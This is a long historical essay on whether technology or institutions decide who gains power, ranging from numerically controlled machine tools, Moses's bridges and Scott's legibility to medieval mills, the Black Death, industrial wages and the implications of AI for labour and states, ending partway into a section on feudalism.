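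Historians disagreed about the book that came out of this research, *Forces of Production* (1984). The obituary *David F. Noble* (2011) reports that Merritt Roe Smith admired it but thought it neglected economic explanations. David Brody, a labour historian who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, accused him of dogmatism and saw a gap between the aims of the military and those of corporate industry. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (1984), Noble cited a study in which direct labour made up about 10% of the cost of metalworking but attracted 80% of the engineering effort. He took the mismatch as a hint that managers wanted more than savings, but engineers may focus on labour because it is easier to save than steel.

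Britain provides a rough check on these arguments, because four projects there set out to develop automatic controllers for machine tools in the mid-1950s. Hamilton (1997) reports that the expected customers never appeared and that the firms abandoned all the early projects. This supports the argument about Air Force money but fits less well with the argument about control. British employers also had trouble with their machinists, but apparently did not think ending it was worth paying for the machines themselves.

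In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die business in Michigan, objected that about 90% of numerically controlled machines stood in small workshops. There, he wrote, an experienced machinist planned the work as well as running the machine, and so gained skill rather than losing it. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines. That refutes Kuttner's figure, but the same plants had 60% of all machine tools, so by then the new machines were no more concentrated in big plants than the old ones. The claim that numerical control favoured large firms fits the 1950s much better than the 1980s.

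Noble's essay is most useful on what happened after the machines arrived. Managers had expected to replace machinists with button-pushers, but cutters wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so somebody skilled had to stand by and correct the cut. Those workers then resumed pacing by turning the speed dial down to 70% or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers programmed the machines at 130% to compensate. Others locked the dial, and then found that they could not produce good parts.

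At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators edit the programs on the newer computerised machines. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had about as many workers and the same types of machine, operators edited programs every day. A programmer there told Noble that the operator knows best. The Norwegian workers had a powerful union, which had hired its own computer researchers and appointed a "data shop steward" to examine every system that management proposed. This was unusual even in Norway, but it shows that the same equipment can support very different divisions of control, depending on who may change its settings.

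### The bridges to Jones Beach

The political theorist Langdon Winner went further in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", arguing that a designer can build a social ranking into a physical object. The object then maintains the ranking without anyone's help, whereas the managers in Lynn had to keep enforcing their rule. His main example was the bridges over the Long Island parkways built by Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1960s. Winner wrote that Moses made the bridges too low for buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from places such as Jones Beach.

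Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges traced Caro's version to two conversations. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had ordered low bridges. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, remembered measuring a bridge with a yardstick and finding that it was only eleven feet high at the kerb. Joerges found no earlier source.

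He also argued that the bridges were not needed to exclude anyone. American park authorities barred buses and lorries from nearly all parkways, which they saw as long, thin parks for pleasure driving. Long Island also had a railway and plenty of ordinary roads. A Manhattan Institute article mentions a summer 1937 bus timetable listing several daily services from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. The same article quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson, who said the landscape architect in charge of the bridges told him their height was a matter of cost.

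Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, later compared the clearances of 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on three slightly older parkways nearby. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) reports that eastbound clearances on the Moses road averaged 2.73 metres, while the averages for the other three were 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres. Four of the Moses bridges were under eight feet (2.44 metres), according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth, although he accepts that the general ban on buses had nothing to do with race and notes that Moses planned bus stops at another beach.

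These measurements counter the objection that Moses built his bridges the way everyone else did. They make it more likely that he meant to exclude people, but they do not show that the bridges kept them out. Joerges quotes a 1951 report in which Moses wrote that an 80-cent fare was driving low-income families to crowded Coney Island instead. Moses had also blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach, and that probably kept out more people than any bridge did. The best defence of Winner is that bridges last longer than rules, since a later official could have lifted the ban on buses with a signature but would then have had to rebuild the bridges to let buses through.

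Joerges was equally interested in how the story of Moses's bridges spread. Scholars changed details as they repeated it. In some versions, Moses was an architect and the parkways were the only roads to the sea. Even Winner, in *A Baleia e o Reator (prefácio segunda edição)*, a later preface to his own book, puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway instead of the parkways.

Winner also argued, independently of the bridge example, that some technologies require a certain social order, or at least suit one much better than another. His example was nuclear power, because whoever owns a reactor has to guard it and run it through a strict chain of command. Training a frontier AI model may be similar, because it takes so much money and equipment that few organisations can attempt it. But a trained model is easier to change than a bridge. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can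 change what it refuses to do for every customer overnight, and anyone with the skill can retrain an open-weight model.

### From plantation account books to Babbage

Noble and Winner describe people who chose a particular design. Other writers study inherited methods, which can carry old relations of power into new machines without anyone choosing them. In *Accounting for Slavery* (2018), the historian Caitlin Rosenthal studied the business records of plantations in the West Indies and the American South. On cotton plantations, overseers wrote down how many pounds each enslaved person picked each day, often in preprinted books with a line for every worker. Owners used the figures to compare people, set their tasks and put a price on them. Rosenthal argues that slavery made such records more useful because enslaved people could not leave, whereas a mill owner whose workers left after a few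 months learned little from a long record of each one.

In *Origin Stories*, Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argues that modern computing began as a means of disciplining labour that planters had first developed. Guides to plantation management circulated among British capitalists. In 1832 Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, published a book on factories. Like the planters' manuals, it advised employers to record how many workers each task needed and how much each one produced. Babbage also noticed that an employer who splits a complex job into simple parts can pay less for most of them. Whittaker argues that his engines applied the same division to mental work.

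The resemblance between plantation and factory is well documented. Whittaker quotes the historian Thomas Holt, who found that planters aimed at central surveillance, a controlled pace and written rules, as factory owners later did. Her case for linking Babbage to the plantation is much weaker. She concedes that his engagement with slavery is "much thinner" than his writing on British workers, and that he opposed slavery. She relies mainly on a note in one of his books, which cites testimony about the cruelty of slavery that had appeared in a magazine article. The same article also raised concerns about British output if other countries kept their slaves.

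Babbage traced the division of mental labour to a different source, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony. In the 1790s de Prony produced huge mathematical tables by giving most of the sums to people who needed only to add and subtract. He said he got the idea from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory. Whittaker replies that plantations had anticipated Smith too. That may be so, but it doesn't show that anyone copied them. Anyone who has to supervise hundreds of unwilling people might arrive at lists, quotas and overseers independently.

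Rosenthal is more cautious, and does not claim that modern management descends directly from slavery. Her evidence does refute the idea that careful data and free labour belong together. It is less clear that the records made people work harder. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode used the same kind of picking books to show that the daily amount picked per person rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, and they credit mainly better varieties of cotton. Whittaker sees the plantation's methods surviving in gig work and in software that monitors employees. Rosenthal's point about leaving may be more useful for that comparison than the question of descent, since a worker with another job to go to can leave rather than meet a quota.

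### The watchtower

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault gave the rival tradition its most famous image, the Panopticon, a prison that the English reformer Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Skidelsky (2014), in *The Programmed Prospect Before Us*, describes it as a circular building with a central inspection tower. One watchman there could observe the inmates, who could never tell whether he was looking.

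A prisoner who might be watched at any moment has to behave all the time. Foucault argued that the prisoner eventually supervises himself, whether or not anyone is watching. He called this kind of power discipline. It works through observation, timetables and constant comparison with a norm, and needs little force. A school examination, for example, ranks pupils, adds to their records, and teaches them to see themselves as above or below average. Discipline doesn't need a lord or owner to direct it, and the teachers who mark the examinations are themselves inspected.

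Foucault opened his book with the public torture and execution of a man who had attacked Louis XV in 1757, followed by the daily timetable of a Paris institution for young prisoners from about eighty years later. Much of his other evidence consists of rules, plans and manuals. This is the main weakness of his argument, because such documents show what the authorities hoped for but not whether they achieved it. Nobody built Bentham's prison to his plan. The historian Michael Ignatieff, whom Joerges quotes, called it a "symbolic caricature" of the disciplinary thinking of the time.

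The machine shops also provide evidence against Foucault's account of surveillance. Noble retells a scene recorded by the sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in one in the 1940s. A superintendent demanded 25 or 30 pieces by eleven o'clock. Two men standing nearby laughed, and the superintendent had to grin and walk away. The machinists knew that he was watching and what he considered normal, but they ignored him together. Bentham planned to keep his prisoners in separate cells, and perhaps that isolation mattered as much for controlling them as the tower did.

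Skidelsky thinks digital technology has made Bentham's idea practical at work. Companies break jobs into small tasks, as the engineer Frederick Taylor recommended in the early twentieth century, and use computers to monitor each one. *Authoritarian Recursions* (Oguz, 2025) describes AI software that supervises examinations through a student's webcam and flags suspicious eye movements, typing and background noise. A student who sits alone, unsure which glance will be flagged, is more like Bentham's prisoner than a machinist was under Taylor's system. The essay also cites research in which such software flagged students with darker skin far more often, with no evidence that they cheated more. But it interprets other people's texts and does not measure whether students come to police themselves.

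The Panopticon hardly fits other uses of AI. It works only if people know that someone may be watching, whereas a system that chooses a viewer's next video works just as well, and perhaps better, when the viewer has forgotten about it.

### When trains outran the clerks

Foucault described how people come to obey but said less about why so many new methods of recording appeared in the nineteenth century. The American sociologist James Beniger offered an answer in *The Control Revolution* (1986). Before steam power, goods travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, and a merchant could keep track of them by letter. Railways and steam-driven factories then handled so many goods so quickly that managers lost track of them, which Beniger called a crisis of control.

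In October 1841, two passenger trains of the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on. The company responded with strict timetables, regular written reports and a chain of command that made particular people responsible for each stretch of line. In the 1880s, a new kind of mill could produce far more oatmeal than Americans wanted to eat, so the company behind Quaker Oats advertised it as a breakfast food for everyone. Beniger saw the telegraph, the punched card, the large office, mass advertising and eventually the computer as parts of one long effort to catch up with the speed of industry.

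He also explained that an office copes with more information than anyone can read by ignoring most of it. Officials can control a large system only after they have decided which facts to leave out. On a freight form, for example, clerks record only the cargo's weight, destination and owner, because they would never finish if they had to record everything about it.

Beniger's theory is flawed because a need does not produce its own solution. Somebody has to want the new method and pay for it, and might have preferred another. JoAnne Yates studied the records of three American companies in *Control through Communication* (1989) and found that growth alone did not bring in new filing and reporting systems. A manager had to believe in them and push for them. Beniger also uses "control" too broadly. The word covers a timetable that stops trains from colliding, which protects the driver as well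 as the company. It also covers a locked dial on a milling machine, which settles a dispute in management's favour over pacing, a crisis only for the managers.

Software companies may now have what Beniger called a crisis of control, because AI writes code faster than their engineers can read it. If they use more AI to check the code, they will be responding as the railways did when they hired clerks to keep track of trains.

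### The governor's list of surnames

The political scientist James Scott moved the argument from companies to governments. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he used "legibility" to mean how far a state can see, count and classify its people and their property. The Egyptian officials who predicted the harvest from the height of the Nile had made farming legible in this sense.

In the middle of the nineteenth century, most people in the Philippines had no fixed family name. Many had taken religious names such as de la Cruz, and brothers might use different ones. If a town's tax list contained thirty men called Juan de la Cruz, an official from the capital could not tell which had paid. He would have to ask the local headman, who knew everybody but might be protecting a relative. If one Juan moved to the next town and called himself Juan de los Santos, the official could no longer use the list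 to trace him.

In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, ordered every family to take a permanent surname. His staff compiled an alphabetical catalogue of about 60,000 surnames and sent pages of it to the provinces, for local officials to assign names from. In some towns nearly everyone received a name beginning with the same letter. Clavería told officials to reject documents that did not use the new names, and told schoolteachers to make sure children used them.

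With a working register, the official can find the right Juan without asking anybody. He can match the tax list with a court record or another town's list, and a son is still listed after his father dies. The register gives the central government power over the taxpayer and also over the headman, whose private knowledge is no longer so valuable. The change was less thorough than the governor wanted. Scott notes gaps in the records, which suggest that both officials and ordinary people were slow to comply.

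Scott thought legibility could also help people, since a state that knows where they live can vaccinate them. He blamed the great disasters of planning on a combination of legibility, overconfident planners, an authoritarian government and a society too weak to resist. Critics answer that he chose his main cases from among the failures and saw registration mostly from the state's side. The historian Simon Szreter points out that English parishes began registering baptisms, marriages and burials in 1538, and that ordinary people came to use such records to prove an inheritance or a right to poor relief, so a person without a record could go hungry.

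AI may change an important part of Scott's argument, because a government could use it to learn a great deal about its people without first simplifying how they are named or recorded. Clavería had to assign surnames across the Philippines before his clerks could keep track of people. Software that recognises faces, or reads handwriting and rambling letters, can sort people whose details were never put into a standard form. Without that earlier step, people would also lose a chance to notice what the government was doing and resist by delaying.

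### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, draws on both ways of thinking. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) introduces his argument that large AI models are a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, and should not be treated as intelligent agents. A social technology gives people a simplified picture of a society too complex for any of them to know. The price of wheat sums up the harvests and guesses of thousands of strangers, a census table sums up a country by leaving out most of what is true of each person, and an AI model sums up an enormous amount of what people have written. Farrell compares such summaries to a "lossy" JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail.

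A woman who looks after a neighbour's children in return for a room might apply to the council for housing. The paper form asks whether she is a tenant or an owner, and whether she has a job. None of the boxes fits. With an AI system, she can explain everything in a letter, but the model gives the housing officer only a one-line summary, "no income, no tenancy". Both the form and the summary leave out this arrangement. She could see that the form had no box for her and complain, but she may never see the summary, and the officer cannot easily find out why the model left out the childcare.

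This helps explain how a company could gain power from AI without giving anyone orders. If thousands of offices rely on the same model, the developer's training decisions affect what they all overlook. Like Noble, Farrell also asks who is paying. He attributes the boom to the huge cost of training frontier models, science fiction's influence on the industry's thinking, and chips and data centres. He thinks AI might end up as something like a utility run by a few companies, or as a disorderly mass of open-weight models that governments find hard to regulate.

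Farrell's comparison of AI to markets and bureaucracies has weak points. No one owns the market for wheat, and a housing department answers to a council and the courts, but a frontier model belongs to a company that can retrain it when it likes. Calling AI a social technology can therefore make it sound more public than it is. AI systems also carry out long tasks for their users, which bureaucracies can do but prices cannot. Farrell also doubts that AI can make open-ended discoveries rather than just recombine what people already know. AI's new results in mathematics and science have made that doubt outdated, but his account of simplified pictures does not depend on it.

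A comparison like the one between the factories in Lynn and Kongsberg could show which tradition describes AI better. Suppose two housing departments use the same model to summarise applicants, but only one lets its officers overrule the summaries. If applicants do equally badly in both, the technique of summarising people is probably to blame. If they do much better where officers can overrule the summaries, the power lies mostly with whoever wrote the department's rules.

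## The case that institutions decide who gains

Historians can compare whole countries in the same way as the two housing departments. Sometimes two societies adopted the same machine or suffered the same disaster and ended up with different hierarchies. Many who study such cases conclude that technology affects how much there is to share, but that law, organisation and the bargaining power of the ruled determine who gets it. Bargaining power here means what people can win by withholding labour, taxes, military service or obedience.

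The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made this case in *Power and Progress* (2023), which covers a thousand years. They reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that machines that raise output will also raise wages. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quotes a recent version of this belief from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that 300 years of history prove it. Workers in industrial countries do live far better than their ancestors did in 1750, and Acemoglu and Johnson agree that technology is part of the reason, but they deny that the improvement came automatically or quickly.

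*Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) gives two conditions for workers to share the gains. One is that the technology makes an extra worker more valuable, which is different from raising output per worker. Suppose ten workers at a laundry wash 500 shirts a day, and an eleventh would add 40. The owner then buys machines that wash 900 shirts a day with four workers running them, and a fifth would add only 10. Output per worker has risen from 50 shirts to 225, but the most the owner would pay for an extra worker has fallen by three quarters. Wages can still rise if cheaper washing attracts so many customers that the laundry needs more people to iron and deliver, or if the machines create new kinds of work.

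The other condition is political. Even when workers become more valuable, an employer who faces no rivals, union or voters may keep the gain.

### The abbot's windmill

The Domesday survey of 1086 recorded about 6,000 watermills in England, and by 1300 the country probably had more than 10,000 mills of all kinds. A mill spared a household hours of grinding by hand, yet Acemoglu and Johnson find little sign that most peasants lived better. They argue that much of the gain went to lords and the Church, which spent heavily on cathedrals and monasteries.

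*Hand-Mills to Wind Turbines* (Bartels, 2012) describes the rules behind the lord's milling monopoly. Lords chose the millers, villagers could not own a mill in common, and millers had an interest in enforcing the monopoly. The monopoly let the lord charge more. A family allowed to keep a handmill would grind at home if the lord charged more than the labour saved was worth to them. If he banned handmills and rival mills, he could raise the charge until they would rather leave the manor. In 1331 the abbot of St Albans confiscated his tenants' handmills and paved a floor of the monastery with the stones.

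Windmills threatened such monopolies, because anyone with a windy field could build one without owning a stretch of river. In 1191, according to the Mills Archive's *Medieval mills and milling*, Abbot Samson of Bury St Edmunds ordered the destruction of a windmill that Herbert the dean had built without his permission. According to the abbey's chronicler, Jocelin of Brakelond, Herbert said that nobody should be denied the use of the wind, and that he meant to grind only his own corn. Samson answered that the townspeople would take their corn there too, and that he could not lawfully stop them because they were free men. Herbert pulled the mill down himself before the abbot's men arrived.

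Samson did not always win so easily. The chronicle, which Fordham University publishes online, also describes his attempt to make London merchants pay tolls at his fair. They stayed away together for two years, and the fair lost so much trade that he agreed to a settlement in which some of them would pay the toll and immediately get it back, so that neither side had to give up its claim. In 1196 he demanded more service from his knights, who refused to answer except as a group. The king's chief justice ruled that each must answer for himself, and they gave in, first an earl, then two or three at a time. Samson seized and sold the cattle of the last to hold out.

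Milling does not explain these different results. The merchants could go to other fairs, while the knights held their land from the abbot and lost their case once a judge had separated them.

Lords seized the benefits of mills, but many of those mills might not have existed without them. *Mills, cranes, and the great divergence* compares medieval western Europe, where the use of mills and cranes grew, with the Middle East, where it shrank or never began. The study rejects religion, geography, technical knowledge, wages and the cost of capital as explanations, and finds that differences in lordship and in the security of property fit best. The privileges used against Herbert's windmill may have been why lords paid for so many others. They may also have influenced mill design. Munro (2002), in *Industrial Energy from Water-Mills in the European Economy, Fifth to Eighteenth Centuries*, reports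 the historian Richard Holt's view that landlords who wanted a milling monopoly favoured the more powerful vertical waterwheel.

The monopoly was also weaker in practice than in law. The historian John Langdon has argued that many English peasants of the early fourteenth century could choose where to grind their grain. But the abbot was not alone in his reaction. In the late 1190s, in a case described by the University of Houston, monks sued a neighbour, William Wade, over a new windmill, and the royal court ordered him to tear it down.

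### After the Black Death

Between 1347 and 1351, the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. Historians use it as a natural comparison because the same disease struck societies with different laws. The deaths left survivors with more land each and made their labour scarce. Many survivors were serfs, peasants who owed a lord labour or dues and could not leave without permission.

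England's Parliament tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but lords short of tenants undermined it by taking in one another's runaways. In the revolt of 1381, the people of St Albans broke up the abbot's floor, which was paved with their millstones, and carried off pieces of them. The rebels lost, but by the middle of the fifteenth century a labourer's wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague, and by 1500 serfdom there had almost disappeared. In eastern Europe, serfdom became stricter. A Polish law of 1496 let only one peasant a year leave each village, and in 1649 Russia bound its serfs to their lords permanently.

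Historians had often explained the end of serfdom by population decline alone, since peasants could demand better terms when they were scarce. Robert Brenner, an American historian, objected in 1976 that population also fell in Poland, where peasants did not become free. He attributed the difference to how peasants and lords were organised. Villages in western Germany had bargained with their lords for centuries over common land and rents, and many elected their own officers. East of the river Elbe, lords had directed much of the settlement, so peasants had less experience of resisting them. A single lord also often controlled a whole village, which left peasants no rival lord nearby to turn to.

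The German historian Heide Wunder replied that eastern villages had strong communities as well. Brenner's argument may also be circular if the main evidence that western peasants were strong is that they won.

Six years before Brenner, the economist Evsey Domar argued that scarce labour can cause serfdom. Suppose a family can grow 100 baskets of grain on unclaimed land. A landowner with similar land has to offer them at least 100 baskets to work for him, but they would grow only 100 there, so he gets nothing. To live off their work without doing any himself, he must stop them from leaving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two can.

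Domar's explanation fits Russia, with its huge open frontier. He admitted that it does not fit England, where landlords had the same motive after the plague but serfdom still faded, so he added that coercion also needs a government willing to enforce it. The two explanations work best together. Scarcity makes each peasant worth more to a lord, which gives the lord a reason to tie him down, but it also makes it easier for the peasant to find another lord. The result depends largely on whether lords return one another's runaways and whether the state helps catch them.

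Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie later tested Domar's idea on more than 11,000 villages in Bohemia in 1757, all under the same political system. Lords extracted more forced labour where land was plentiful relative to workers. This suggests that once the law allows coercion, a shortage of workers makes it worse.

The plague is a less clean natural experiment than it looks, though. In 2022, Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen to trace how farming changed after the plague. They found that it declined sharply in Scandinavia, France and south-western Germany but held steady or even grew in much of Poland and the Baltic, so labour may never have become as scarce there as in England. The Polish law also came a century and a half after the plague, when landowners were earning good money by exporting grain. The safest conclusion is that scarce labour does not free people by itself,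 and the Russian case is better evidence for this than the Polish one.

### Engels' pause

Better data exist for industrial Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (what wages could buy) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen called the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845.

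Machinery both helped and harmed cotton workers. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 by 1795. Cheap yarn created so much work for handloom weavers that 1780 to 1800 was their golden age. Then, between 1806 and 1820, their real wages more than halved. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

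Acemoglu and Johnson blame the weavers' hardship on both the power loom and the weavers' lack of political power. Before 1832, fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and for most of this period the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

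The power loom spread rather late to explain the collapse in handloom weavers' wages. Edward Baines, in his 1835 history of the cotton trade, estimated that Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820, when there were still more than 200,000 handloom weavers. E. P. Thompson, the historian whom Acemoglu and Johnson discuss alongside Ricardo, thought that employers had begun cutting rates well before the machines spread, once the weavers had lost the protection of custom and law. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808. This history fits the institutional view better than the view that looms alone caused the collapse. But weaving was easy to learn and thousands had crowded into it, so wages would probably have fallen even under a friendlier Parliament.

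Economic historians also dispute the national averages. Charles Feinstein found wage growth about as slow as Allen did, while Gregory Clark found it was faster. In 2022 Nicholas Crafts argued that labour's share of national income hardly changed, and that the result depends on which prices one uses. An employer compares wages with the price of the cloth he sells, while a weaver compares them with the price of bread. Because cloth became much cheaper but bread did not, employers could pay out the same share of their income while their workers could afford little more food. If Crafts is right, some of the blame belongs to the landowners in Parliament rather than the mill owners, because the landowners' Corn Laws kept out cheap foreign grain from 1815 to 1846.

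Allen explains the pause in wage growth by a shortage of capital, not by who held power. In his model, the new machinery made capital scarce and profits high. The owners saved much of those profits, and eventually there was enough equipment to raise wages. On this view, the pause would have ended without any reform. The timing lends him some support, since wages were already growing around the middle of the century, before most working men could vote and before unions gained secure legal status in 1871. Acemoglu and Johnson can answer that new kinds of work, from the railways onwards, raised wages first and that organised workers then won a larger share. The wage figures alone cannot settle the question, because the new jobs, the reforms and the growing stock of machines all came within a few decades of one another.

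### The cotton gin

The British mills needed raw cotton, and enslaved people in the American South came to grow most of it. The type of cotton that grows well inland has sticky seeds, and one person picking them out could clean only about a pound a day. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 could clean about fifty pounds a day.

The cotton gin strengthened slavery even though it saved a great deal of labour. It removed the bottleneck of cleaning cotton, so planters wanted many more people to plant and pick it. The United States had about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. Over that period, slaveholders moved or sold roughly a million enslaved people from the older states to the new cotton lands.

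Machines that took over one step in making cloth made the people who did an adjacent step by hand more valuable. Spinning machines had done this for weavers in Lancashire by 1790, and the cotton gin had done it for enslaved field workers in Georgia by 1800. The weavers received the added value as pay, but the field workers' owners took it, and by 1860 an owner could sell a young man in New Orleans for about $1,800. This is the clearest case of one industry's technology producing opposite results under different laws.

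The gin did not make slavery necessary for growing cotton. Indian peasants had used simpler gins for centuries. The South kept its gins after the Civil War, and by about 1880 it was growing more cotton than before the war, much of it on land worked by sharecroppers, who gave the landowner part of the crop as rent. Many of them were deep in debt and far from free in practice, but nobody could sell them. But without the gin, slaveholders would have had much less reason to expand, and slavery might have been easier to abolish.

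### Soldiers, taxes and votes

Rulers have sometimes needed ordinary people to fight as well as to work, and a government that needs millions of willing soldiers has to offer them something in return. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population serves in war.

The best evidence concerns taxes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared countries that raised mass armies in the First World War with countries that did not, and found that those with mass armies increased their top tax rates much more. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. The need for money explains part of the increase, but the countries that mobilised could have taxed everyone more heavily and instead chose to put much of the burden on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage think people were persuaded by an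 argument about fairness, that a state conscripting poor men to fight should also take more of rich men's wealth.

The link with voting is weaker. Swedish reformers campaigned under the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote", and most Swedish men gained the vote within a decade of the 1901 conscription law. Britain's 1918 reform expanded its electorate from under 8 million to more than 21 million. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without fighting a major war, and Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most Black residents from voting until the 1960s. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in neighbouring countries. Fear of revolt may have mattered as much as gratitude to soldiers, though both gave people without the vote bargaining power.

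### The determinist's reply

A determinist can accept all these cases and ask where the bargaining power came from. Massimiliano Onorato, with Scheve and Stasavage, studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could move and feed them, and that accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. If mass armies brought higher taxes on the rich, then railways contributed to those taxes. Factories also made strikes easier to organise by bringing hundreds of workers under one roof, whereas weavers had been scattered in cottages.

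This reply is partly right. Technology can change how many people a ruler needs and how easily they can act together, and some writers on AI expect AI to end rulers' need for people altogether. But railways also carried the Russian tsar's conscripts, who got very little in return, so a ruler's need for people does not determine what they receive. The determinist case is strongest over centuries and large regions, as in the spread of cavalry that Turchin and colleagues studied, and weakest over the few decades of a weaver's or voter's adult life.

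The institutional view has its own weakness. "Institutions" can mean almost anything that is not a machine, including laws, customs, unions and beliefs, so a writer can always find one that fits the outcome. The argument is convincing when the writer identifies a particular rule and shows what happened with and without it. Samson's quarrels and the cotton trade come close to this. A general statement that power determines who benefits is unconvincing, because we often judge who had power by who benefited.

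### AI in an unequal country

Acemoglu and Johnson apply their two conditions to AI. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work* summarises their view that automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected. AI could do the same if companies mainly use it to replace and monitor people. It could raise wages if companies use it to create new tasks and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

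Acemoglu and Johnson's proposals follow from this argument. *Power and Progress* reports that an American company pays about a fifth as much tax when it automates a task as when it hires people to do it, and recommends reducing that advantage. The book also proposes taxing digital advertising and denying patents for surveillance technology. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman objects that journalists and unions, which helped restrain the industrial magnates of the late nineteenth century, are now too weak to do so again. He cites a rare exception, the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which sought to stop studios from replacing writers with AI. He also notes that Acemoglu and Johnson never discuss public ownership. His first objection is more serious, because if power decides who gains, people without power can hardly win the reforms that would give them some.

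In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that the harm AI does depends on when it arrives. He thinks the damage would probably have been limited if the same technology had appeared in the United States of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes on the rich were high, regulators were strong and inequality of income and wealth was very low by historical standards. By his account, American wealth is now far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, and the rich have used their influence to weaken taxes, worker protection and antitrust law. He expects this inequality to magnify the harm, unless AI itself provokes a revolt against inequality.

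Nobody can run Krugman's experiment, but the period he chose had its own wave of automation. Machines harvested less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by the late 1960s. Many of the sharecroppers they displaced were Black southerners who could not vote, and the country's fairly equal incomes did not protect them. This counts against nostalgia for the 1950s more than against Krugman's main point, since the people harmed by a machine again lacked political power. It also suggests that national inequality figures are a poor guide to what will happen to a particular group.

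Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI, makes a similar argument in moral terms. Leo XIV dated it to the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 response to the conflict between capital and labour. A commentary, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls the parallel with the factory age explicit and intentional. That is true of the parallel between the two popes, but the encyclical describes the industrial age mainly through what the Church taught about it, and its discussion of unemployment refers to the present "fourth industrial revolution".

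Leo XIV credits the unions, cooperatives and other associations that grew out of *Rerum Novarum* (1891) with a decisive part in improving labour law, but says they are no longer enough by themselves. He wants companies that introduce AI to take measures to protect jobs and retrain workers, and outsiders to be able to check that they have done so. He gives the Church's own tradition a little too much credit, since British workers had built unions and cooperatives decades before 1891.

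Leo also writes that AI, like every major technological shift, tends to increase the power of people who already have money, expertise and data. That isn't true of every shift. Richard Arkwright, a tailor's son, became enormously rich from spinning machinery, and factory owners like him gradually won political influence from the landed aristocracy, though their workers did not share in it for decades. OpenAI fits Leo's claim better. It began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to work free of any need for financial return, but as the cost of training models rose, it created a profit-making arm to attract investors.

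## What medieval historians mean by feudalism

Medieval historians disagree about what "feudal" means, and many have stopped using the word, though Abbot Samson, with his mills, his court and his reluctant knights, looks like a typical feudal lord. This makes it awkward to compare AI companies with feudal lords, because an analogy should start from a case we understand better than the present one.

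Suppose a count in thirteenth-century France gives a knight a village where thirty families farm. In return, the knight swears loyalty and promises to fight for the count for forty days a year. The families give the knight part of their grain. When a villager steals a pig, the knight holds the trial and keeps the fine. Most historians would once have called this arrangement feudal, but for different reasons. Some would point to the knight's bargain with the count, some to his right to judge the villagers, and others to the grain they owed him.

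### The knight's bargain

The historian Elizabeth Brown collected many of the rival definitions of feudalism in *The Tyranny of a Construct* (1974), the article that began the modern attack on the word. The historian François-Louis Ganshof, who was interested in the bargain between the count and the knight, gave one of the narrower definitions.

Ganshof defines feudalism as a set of obligations between two free men, a lord and a vassal. The vassal owes the lord obedience and service, mainly in war. The lord owes the vassal protection and a living, and usually provides the living by granting a fief, which is land the vassal holds in return for his service.

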